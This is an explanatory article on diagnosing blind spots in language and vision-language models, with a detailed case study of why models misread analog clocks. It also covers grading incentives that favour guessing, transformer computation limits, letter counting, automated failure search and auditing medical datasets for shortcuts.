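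This experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful repair. It doesn't show how many of existing models' false statements result from such scores, because nobody retrained a model under a different scoring rule. The table also contains some evidence that developers can resist the incentive, since Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions, answering 37% correctly and 30% incorrectly.

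*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that the way tests are graded favours guessing, but adds that training on human feedback can also reward confident answers whether or not they are right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never state a falsehood if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". Both claims can be true if Xu and colleagues' definition counts a failure to answer as an error.

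Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a further, practical objection. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt states a penalty for mistakes but keep guessing otherwise, and people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be.

### When several rules fit the same data

Even for facts that follow a rule, the data may not determine which rule a model learns. Suppose the training examples contain only two kinds of pair, 0 → 0 and 2 → 4. Doubling the first number fits both, and so does squaring it. A million more copies of these pairs would still fit both rules equally well, but for an input of 3, doubling gives 6 and squaring gives 9.

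Adding the example 3 → 9 rules out doubling, but squaring and x² + x(x − 2)(x − 3) both fit all three examples. For an input of 1, squaring gives 1 and the other formula gives 3. Any finite set of examples leaves some alternatives like this, although most are too odd for a sensible learner to prefer.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the training objective does not constrain a model's behaviour outside the range of its training data. What the model does on new kinds of input therefore depends partly on which rules its architecture and training method favour.

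Chance can also affect a model's blind spots. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports on image models that were identical except for the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. They did about equally well on ordinary test pictures, but their scores on corrupted pictures differed substantially. These differences persisted even in models pretrained on very large datasets.

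Even the order of the training examples can affect how well a model handles new kinds of picture. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained versions of CLIP to judge whether two shapes were the same. Within each training set-up, every run started from the same weights and used the same pictures, and only the way the pictures were grouped into batches varied. In the two set-ups that did best on new kinds of picture, most of the five runs did well, but one or two did much worse on all three sets of new pictures.

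These results count against the strong version of the training explanation, because if two runs on the same data can fail differently, we can't fully predict the failures from a list of what the data left out. The data still matter, since a few training examples on which the rules disagree can make the model more likely to learn the right one, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

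Some failures could remain even with perfect data, because the network can't carry out the necessary computation. A transformer produces each token by passing vectors through a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds more vectors to process in parallel but no more layers, so the number of sequential steps it can take doesn't grow.

Researchers describe this limit using threshold circuits, which are built from gates that output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that circuits within these bounds can closely approximate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to transformers that calculate far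 more precisely than any real one.

TC⁰ probably doesn't include the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. The route may be long, and each step depends on the last. Making the transformer wider is unlikely to help. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that, at a fixed depth, the width would probably have to grow faster than any power of the input length.

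A little more depth does help. If each layer could join pairs of known routes end to end, the longest route covered would double with every layer, so ten layers would cover routes of 1,024 streets. Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length is therefore enough for this problem.

Writing out intermediate steps, often called chain of thought, is another way around the limit. When a model writes down each junction it reaches, the next pass can start from there, so the model can take as many steps as it has room to write. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises how much this adds for an input of length n:

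| Number of written steps | What an idealised transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything solvable in time proportional to n, and nothing that needs more than about n² |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits the polynomial result to Merrill and Sabharwal. "Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input length, which covers most calculations computers do in practice.

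The proofs that transformers can solve a problem show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. A transformer with room for enough written steps could find any route, yet it may never have learned a reliable way to search. The proven limits concern inputs that grow without bound. A real model has a maximum input length, so a network with enough layers might solve every case a user is likely to try. The claim that finding routes lies outside TC⁰ also depends on a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

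When diagnosing a blind spot, it is useful to check whether the model was allowed to reason in writing. If a task needs many dependent steps and the model must answer at once, more examples may only teach it shortcuts that work on short inputs. If the model fails even with plenty of room to reason, the lack of written steps is unlikely to be the cause, and its training is a more plausible explanation.

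### Why counting letters is hard

Letter counting seems like a good candidate for a failure that no amount of data could fix, because tokenisation hides the letters. If a tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the input doesn't show that the pieces contain one, zero and two r's. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 words and found that it often failed.

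The limit on computation doesn't explain why models miscount the r's in a word. Threshold gates are good at counting, and the number of r's in each token never changes, so a transformer could in principle store those numbers and add them up in one pass.

Tokenisation doesn't make spelling impossible to learn either. Text contains many clues to how words are spelled, including dictionaries, rhymes and people spelling out their names. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. R1 had evidently learned the spelling in training, although it received the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE".

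Kalai and colleagues attribute the V3 error to a poor model rather than missing facts. They also consider whether the question was unlike the training text, but think R1's success makes this less likely to be the main cause. That comparison assumes the two models had similar data. R1's extra training may have taught it to spell words out, in which case that training fixed the failure without a change to the tokeniser.

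*CharBench* (2025) compared words that tokenisers split in different ways. The models' accuracy at counting a letter was strongly related to how many times the letter occurred and more weakly related to how the word was split. This suggests that counting itself is part of the difficulty, as it was with animals' legs. But words that split differently also differ in length and familiarity, so the comparison can't isolate the tokeniser's effect.

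*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests a larger contrast, between English text and random strings. English averages 3.2 characters per token and random strings only 1.9, so tokenisation hides less of the spelling in random strings. If hidden spelling were the only obstacle, models should do better on random strings. A worse score wouldn't rule out tokenisation as a cause, though, because random strings are also far less familiar.

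To separate the two, a developer would have to train the same network twice on the same text, once with ordinary tokens and once with single letters. If both versions failed equally often, the tokeniser would not be the problem. If only the first failed, adding text that spells out words to its training data would show whether data could make up for the tokeniser. Single letters make the input several times longer, so the developer would also have to decide whether to give both runs the same amount of text or the same amount of computation.

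Newer models correctly answer how many r's are in "strawberry", but the fix may be narrow. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives examples from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failed on slight variants, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r, or on made-up words. It also reports signs from January 2026 that developers had trained models on the original question. The examples came from a few attempts to make the models fail, so they don't show how common the failures were.

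They also predate most of the leading models of 2026. Blind-Spots-Bench covers some newer models, but its text scores mix character-level tasks with many other skills. Any model that can run code can count letters exactly by copying the word into a one-line program, so a wrong answer from one may only mean that the prompt didn't lead it to run code.

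## Diagnosing a new failure step by step

Someone who finds a new failure can investigate it in eight steps, starting with those that take the least work. An early step may be enough, for example if a clearer prompt removes the failure. The steps near the end take much more work, and an investigator learns the most from them by predicting the results first.

| Step | What the result favours | Possible on a closed model? |
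|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the task on many new examples | One kind of example keeps failing: a blind spot. Failures are scattered: chance | Yes |
| 2. Change the prompt, tools and settings | The failure disappears: elicitation. It remains: something in the weights or design | Yes |
| 3. Vary one feature at a time | Unusual examples fail: narrow data. Small details or long tasks fail: perception or computation | Yes |
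| 4. Predict the wrong answers under each cause | They match a common answer: a learned expectation. They fall close to the truth: poor perception | Yes |
| 5. Check the training data | Relevant examples are scarce or lopsided: a data gap is plausible. They are plentiful and varied: look at the objective, reward or architecture | Only with a stand-in |
| 6. Probe the internal vectors | The information is there: the model doesn't use it. Several probes fail: the encoder may have lost it | No |
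| 7. Retrain on changed data | The error changes as predicted and a control doesn't: the data matter | Sometimes, by paid fine-tuning |
| 8. Retest on new variants and unrelated tasks | Both hold up: a general repair. Only the trained kind improves: a narrow one | Yes |

Reading analog clocks is a convenient example for all eight steps because every question has an exact answer and anyone can draw new clocks.

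### Confirming that models misread clocks

ClockBench is a largely private set of questions about pictures of clocks. On the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, people score 90.7%. The best of the 20 models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct, scores 39.4%, and 17 score below 20%. Newer models do better but still fail often. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a figure of 50.6% for GPT-5.4 from Stanford University's AI Index.

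Some ClockBench questions also require a calculation, such as converting the time shown to another time zone. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that models nearly always got the calculation right when they had read the time correctly, so arithmetic doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

It also helps to work out how often a guess would succeed. *It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,247 photographs of clocks and counted an answer as right if the hour was exact and the minutes were off by no more than two. If all times are equally common, a random guess succeeds 1/12 × 5/60 of the time, or 0.7%. Llama-3.2-11B was right 1.4% of the time. It got the minutes right in 8.6% of pictures, against 8.3% for guessing, so it showed almost no sign of reading the minute hand.

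Using a larger model does not reliably fix a failure. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) reports that Molmo2-8B, a small open model, came within one minute of the right time on 39.4% of a controlled set of clock pictures, compared with 22.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Ruling out elicitation

If models don't know how to read a dial, instructions should help. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on photographs of clocks, gauges, rulers and other measuring instruments. Step-by-step instructions for each type of instrument raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and GPT-5's by 0.1. Letting models reason before answering made little difference and sometimes lowered their scores.

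A different kind of request may work better. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) studied how image generators draw clocks, and used newer models to read nearly 5,000 of the drawings. Instead of asking the models for the time, Cazzaniga asked where the shorter and longer hands pointed. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and one of two Claude models separately read each clock, and their answers fell into the same category at least 96% of the time.

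The two models could have agreed without reading the clocks correctly, because the categories were broad and many of the clocks showed ten past ten, which a model biased toward that time would get right anyway. But two models that often misread clocks would be unlikely to agree so closely unless they made the same mistakes. So the newest models may have largely overcome this failure, or they may read clocks better when asked about each hand than when asked for the time. To find out which, an investigator could ask one model both questions about the same clocks and have people check the answers.

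### Finding where the failure begins

*Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) changed one feature of the clock at a time. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 on 150 standard clocks, 150 with a distorted dial like those in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and 150 with thinner hands that ended in arrowheads. Its average error was about 4 minutes on the standard clocks, 23 minutes on the distorted ones and 62 minutes on those with altered hands.

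The altered hands hurt the model's performance more than the distorted dial did, although they look like a smaller change. To test whether the model had trouble seeing where a thin hand pointed, the researchers drew clocks with only an hour hand. The average error was 6.5° for normal hands and 8.1° for altered ones, a difference far too small to explain an error of an hour. The failure therefore seems to begin when the model has to tell several unfamiliar hands apart and combine them.

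The length of the hand may matter too. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a blog post, reports that Anthropic's models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels, but did much worse when it stopped short, as an hour hand usually does. This is only one person's test, but Choi and colleagues' results point the same way. A version of Llama they had trained on clocks correctly read 48% of faces with ordinary numerals and 36% of those with none. Clocks without numerals may also be harder in other ways, so a cleaner test would erase the numerals from the same pictures.

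### Predicting the wrong answers

The earlier test of whether errors match the usual answer works for clocks, but here each cause predicts a specific time. At h hours and m minutes, the angles of the hands, measured clockwise from 12, are

hour hand = 30h + m/2 degrees

minute hand = 6m degrees

At 3:30, the hour hand is at 105° and the minute hand at 180°. A model that swaps them reads the hour as 180/30 = 6 and the minutes as 105/6 = 17.5, so it answers 6:17 or 6:18. The other causes predict different answers:

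| Possible cause | Expected answer when the clock shows 3:30 |
|---|---|
| A learned habit | 10:10, as for every other clock |
| Swapping the hands | 6:17 or 6:18 |
| Misjudging a hand's direction slightly | A near miss, such as 3:27 |
| Rounding the hour hand up to the next numeral | 4:30 |

The investigator should avoid times at which two causes predict the same answer, such as those when the hands nearly overlap.

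To measure hand-swapping, Choi and colleagues scored each answer twice, the second time also accepting the time read with the hands swapped. This raised Llama's score only from 1.4% to 2.0%, and the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open model, from 6.0% to 7.3%. Swapping alone therefore explains few of these models' errors, although the method misses answers that both swap the hands and misjudge a hand's direction.

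Fu, González and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 never mixed up the hands on the standard clocks. On the clocks with arrowheads, it mixed them up in 45 of the 144 pictures they could classify. Its average error was 2.8 hours in those 45 pictures and 15 minutes in the other 99. The same failure can have different causes on different clocks, so an investigator should look at the errors for each design separately.

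### Do advertisements make models answer "10:10"?

Watch advertisements usually show about ten past ten, and a popular claim is that models have learned to give this answer from them. Lin and colleagues tested whether the habit exists. They avoided photographs of clocks at 10:10 and spread the times evenly in their computer-generated pictures. Many models gave the answer anyway:

| Share of answers that were "10:10" | Photographs | Generated pictures |
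|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 29.7% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Guesses spread evenly across the 720 possible times would be "10:10" in about 0.1% of cases. So the habit of answering "10:10" is real, but it can't be the main reason that models misread clocks. Four-fifths of GPT-5's answers to the photographs were times other than 10:10. Llama 4 Maverick almost never answered "10:10", yet it correctly read only 12% of the photographed dials of all kinds.

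The evidence that the habit comes from photographs is good but indirect. When Choi and colleagues collected clock pictures from existing image collections, so many showed times like 10:10 that they kept only some of those. Even then, 1,759 of their pictures showed an hour of 10, while only 754 showed an hour of 6.

Image generators also tend to default to 10:10. Cazzaniga asked 52 of them for three clocks without specifying a time, and in 67% of the pictures all three showed 10:10. When he asked 20 current generators for clocks at three other times, given in digits, all three were right in only 34% of pictures. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found 10:10 on 26% to 48% of the readable clocks from four generators, although the prompts asked for various times. Generators learn what a clock looks like from pictures, so their training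 pictures probably contained many clocks at 10:10.

None of these studies counted how many of those pictures were advertisements, and Cazzaniga says his design can't identify the habit's origin. Photographs may not fully explain the habit either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 32B and 72B have vision encoders of the same size, but they answered "10:10" for 24%, 21% and 73% of the photographs. Something about the largest version's language model or training must have strengthened the habit.

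To test the claim about advertisements, someone could record the time shown on every clock in an open image collection, separating product photographs from the rest. They could then train one model on the whole collection and another with the product photographs replaced by the same number of other clock pictures. If advertisements are responsible, the second model should answer "10:10" much less often.

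### Looking inside and changing the training

If the model's weights are open, the investigator can train a probe to recover the angle of each hand from the vision encoder's vectors. The probe should predict the angle's sine and cosine instead of degrees, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction. If the probe recovers the angles on clocks that the model misreads, the language model isn't using information it receives.

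Retraining can test the suspected cause more directly. Lin and colleagues used GRPO, the reward method described earlier, to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,900 generated pictures of instruments, in which the clocks showed evenly spread times. After training, the model answered "10:10" for 3.4% of clock photographs, down from 23.7%.

This shows that training on evenly spread times can remove the habit of answering 10:10, but not that uneven training data caused it. Always giving the same answer earns almost no reward when the times are evenly spread, so training would discourage the habit whatever its cause. A stronger experiment would train two copies of a model on the same number of clocks, with evenly spread times for one copy and mostly 10:10 for the other. If uneven data causes the habit, only the second copy should acquire it.

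Choi and colleagues' retraining shows how much of the wider failure a developer can repair. Training on 7,236 photographs of clocks raised Llama's accuracy from 1.4% to 45.8%, so its architecture hadn't prevented it from learning the task. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the same photographs, reached only 20.3%. The difference must therefore come from the models' design, their earlier training or how well the training method suited each one.

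Qwen also did better after training on simple drawn clocks (16.1% accuracy) than on realistic clocks from an image generator (14.8%). The researchers suspect the generator moved the hands slightly, which would make some labels wrong. Increasing the number of drawn clocks from 100,000 to a million raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

A repair aimed at the wrong cause should achieve little, as happened with hand-swapping. Choi and colleagues trained the models to prefer the right time to the swapped time. Accepting swapped answers as correct added 2.32 points to Llama's score before this training and 2.26 afterwards. Control training that used ordinary wrong answers instead reduced that gain further, to 2.06. The targeted training raised the three models' accuracy by 0.4 to 2.7 points, which is consistent with the earlier sign that swapping causes few of their errors.

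### Retesting the repair

A test on pictures like those used in training can be badly misleading. Lin and colleagues compared GRPO with two kinds of training on demonstrations, using the same generated pictures:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Generated pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 14.6% |
| GRPO | 35.2% | 19.7% |
| Demonstrations with answers only | 29.7% | 12.5% |
| Demonstrations with explanations | 21.7% | 8.8% |

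Both kinds of demonstration greatly raised the model's score on generated pictures but lowered its score on photographs. GRPO improved both scores, but the gain on photographs was much smaller. The largest gains were on simpler instruments, such as dials with one needle, so a model that has stopped answering "10:10" may still misread clocks.

The researchers also retested the GRPO version on four general benchmarks. Its scores changed by −0.5 to +1.9 points, so the training did no obvious damage to other abilities.

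The retest should include the variants that showed where the failure starts and stops. Fu, González and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 300 more examples from each of their three sets of clocks. Its average error fell by 85% on the standard clocks, to 34 seconds, but by only 22% on those with altered hands, to 48 minutes. Someone who retested only the standard clocks would have thought the problem was solved.

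The evidence suggests that clock-reading errors have more than one cause. Many models up to early 2026 judged the hands' positions poorly, especially on unfamiliar designs. Training on suitable pictures fixed much of this in some models. The "10:10" habit added errors, but mostly in certain models.

### With only paid access

Someone with only paid access to a closed model can still repeat the task, change the prompt, find where the failure starts and stops, and compare the errors with predictions. They should record the exact version, because the developer may replace the model during the investigation. They can examine an open collection of training data in place of the secret one, with the limits described earlier.

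Some companies also sell fine-tuning, which allows a simple intervention. Fu, González and colleagues fine-tuned a 2024 version of GPT-4o that had consistently misread their clocks. Afterwards, it read most new clocks from the same set accurately, so the model's design had not prevented it from reading such clocks.

They take this as a strong sign that GPT-4o's original training lacked relevant examples. But customers can only use the service to add data, not to remove any from the original training, so another cause remains possible. GPT-4.1 could read the standard clocks without fine-tuning. The researchers think OpenAI had probably added more clocks to the model's training data, but outsiders can't check this. Without access to the weights or training data, an investigator can often show that a model behaves as if it has learned a habit, but not where the habit came from.

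### Searching for failures nobody has listed

The eight steps start from a failure that someone has noticed. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, automated the search for new ones. One model, the questioner, writes questions about a photograph, and the model under test answers them. A third model, the verifier, decides whether each question is valid and each answer right. The questioner's reward for a question is

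R = a × (S + L) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, and C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. S is higher when the question differs in meaning from earlier questions about the same photograph that the model got wrong. L is higher when few earlier questions began with the same two words. The constants a and b set the size of the reward and of the penalty for invalid questions. The questioner is therefore rewarded only for a valid question that the other model gets wrong, and is rewarded more if the question is new.

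The researchers tried this on 1,000 photographs, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both the questioner and the model under test. After training, 47.6% of the valid questions produced a wrong answer, up from 32.2%, and the questions covered 126 skills, up from 109.

Without the two novelty terms, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the number of skills fell to 108. The questioner had learned to repeat a few successful templates, such as "How many...". A search rewarded only for causing errors can keep finding a known weakness.

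Larger models failed less often, but how much they improved depended on the task. The failure rate on questions about spotting fine differences fell from 58% for the 3-billion-weight model to 12% for Qwen3-VL-8B, while the rate on recognising logos fell only from 57% to 49%.

These results are candidates for investigation, not confirmed blind spots. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the final answers, and people agreed with its verdicts on only 75% of a sample. The trained questioner also combined more skills in each question. For example, it asked for a traffic light immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Some failures may therefore reflect questions that people would find hard too. The search was also incomplete, since the simpler methods covered six skills that it missed.

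### Grouping errors and avoiding false finds

Another approach is to search a model's existing test results for kinds of examples it often gets wrong. A typical method turns each example into a vector, groups examples with similar vectors and ranks the groups by error rate. A person then looks at the worst groups and tries to identify what the examples in each one have in common, such as clock faces without numerals.

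The investigator doesn't have to guess the weakness in advance, but the method can miss it if the vectors leave out the feature that matters. For example, if the vectors capture a clock's style but not the angles of its hands, clocks with overlapping hands will scatter across many groups.

An experimenter can test such a method by planting a blind spot. For example, they could label square blue clocks with the wrong times in a model's training data, then check that the model fails on them and does well on other clocks. A good method should return a group that contains most of the square blue clocks and little else. Unlike with natural failures, the right answer is known, but a planted weakness may be neater and easier to find.

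Even a good method will produce false finds if it searches enough groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 10% of pictures wrong and that its errors have nothing to do with the kind of picture. An investigator examines 1,000 groups of 50 pictures. The average group contains five errors, but the chance that a particular group contains at least ten is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.025

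where the sum runs from k = 10 to 50 and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from 50. About 25 of the 1,000 groups will therefore seem at least twice as error-prone as average, although none of them really is. A person looking at one of these groups may well find something that its pictures share, and mistake it for a cause.

Keeping the threshold at ten errors and retesting every suspicious group on 50 new pictures is better than raising the threshold to 16. On average, fewer than one of the 25 false finds would pass the retest, while a truly weak group, with an error rate of 30%, would pass it about 96% of the time. A threshold of 16 would also nearly eliminate false finds, but the weak group would reach it only about 43% of the time.

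### Auditing a dataset before training

Developers can also look for likely blind spots before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, which is designed to find features of a medical dataset that a model could use as shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that helps predict the diagnosis in the training data but has no medical connection with it. G-AUDIT ranks features by two scores.

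Utility measures how much the feature reveals about the right answer:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Y is the diagnosis, A is the feature, and H measures uncertainty. Suppose half of 1,000 skin lesions are malignant, so the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit. Two cameras each photographed 500 of the lesions, and 80% of those photographed by the first camera are malignant, compared with 20% for the second. Knowing which camera took the picture reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the camera's utility is 0.28 bits. The published scores also adjust for the number of categories and for agreement by chance.

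Detectability measures whether a model can recover the feature from the picture. The researchers train a network to predict the feature, then test it on pictures it wasn't trained on. A feature is risky when both scores are high, because a model can't use a feature it can't detect, and one that carries no information about the diagnosis wouldn't improve its predictions.

They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, with each lesion classed as malignant or benign:

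| Feature | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest features, such as year and image size, had nothing to do with the patient. The network could recover a picture's original height even though the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions. They think these features indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. A model could then learn that pictures from one clinic more often show malignancy, and fail at a hospital where this isn't true.

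To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial mark that was easy to detect and about as informative as the real features. They then tested the trained model on pictures where the mark's relation to the diagnosis was reversed. AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, fell by about 0.2. That is a large drop, since perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5, but it is a worst case that may never occur in real hospitals.

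Some evidence supports an earlier version of the method. *Data AUDIT* reports in its 2023 abstract that, across hundreds of trained models, the screening reliably identified artefacts that were almost invisible to people.

G-AUDIT can rank only features that someone has recorded, so it would miss a ruler or pen mark in the picture unless the dataset listed such marks. Its scores also can't distinguish a shortcut from a useful medical sign. Age, for example, may have a real connection with skin cancer, so a doctor has to judge which high-scoring features are legitimate. A high score shows only that a model could use a shortcut. To check whether the model does, the developer would test it after training on pictures from clinics and cameras absent from its training data, with the same mix of malignant and benign lesions from each.
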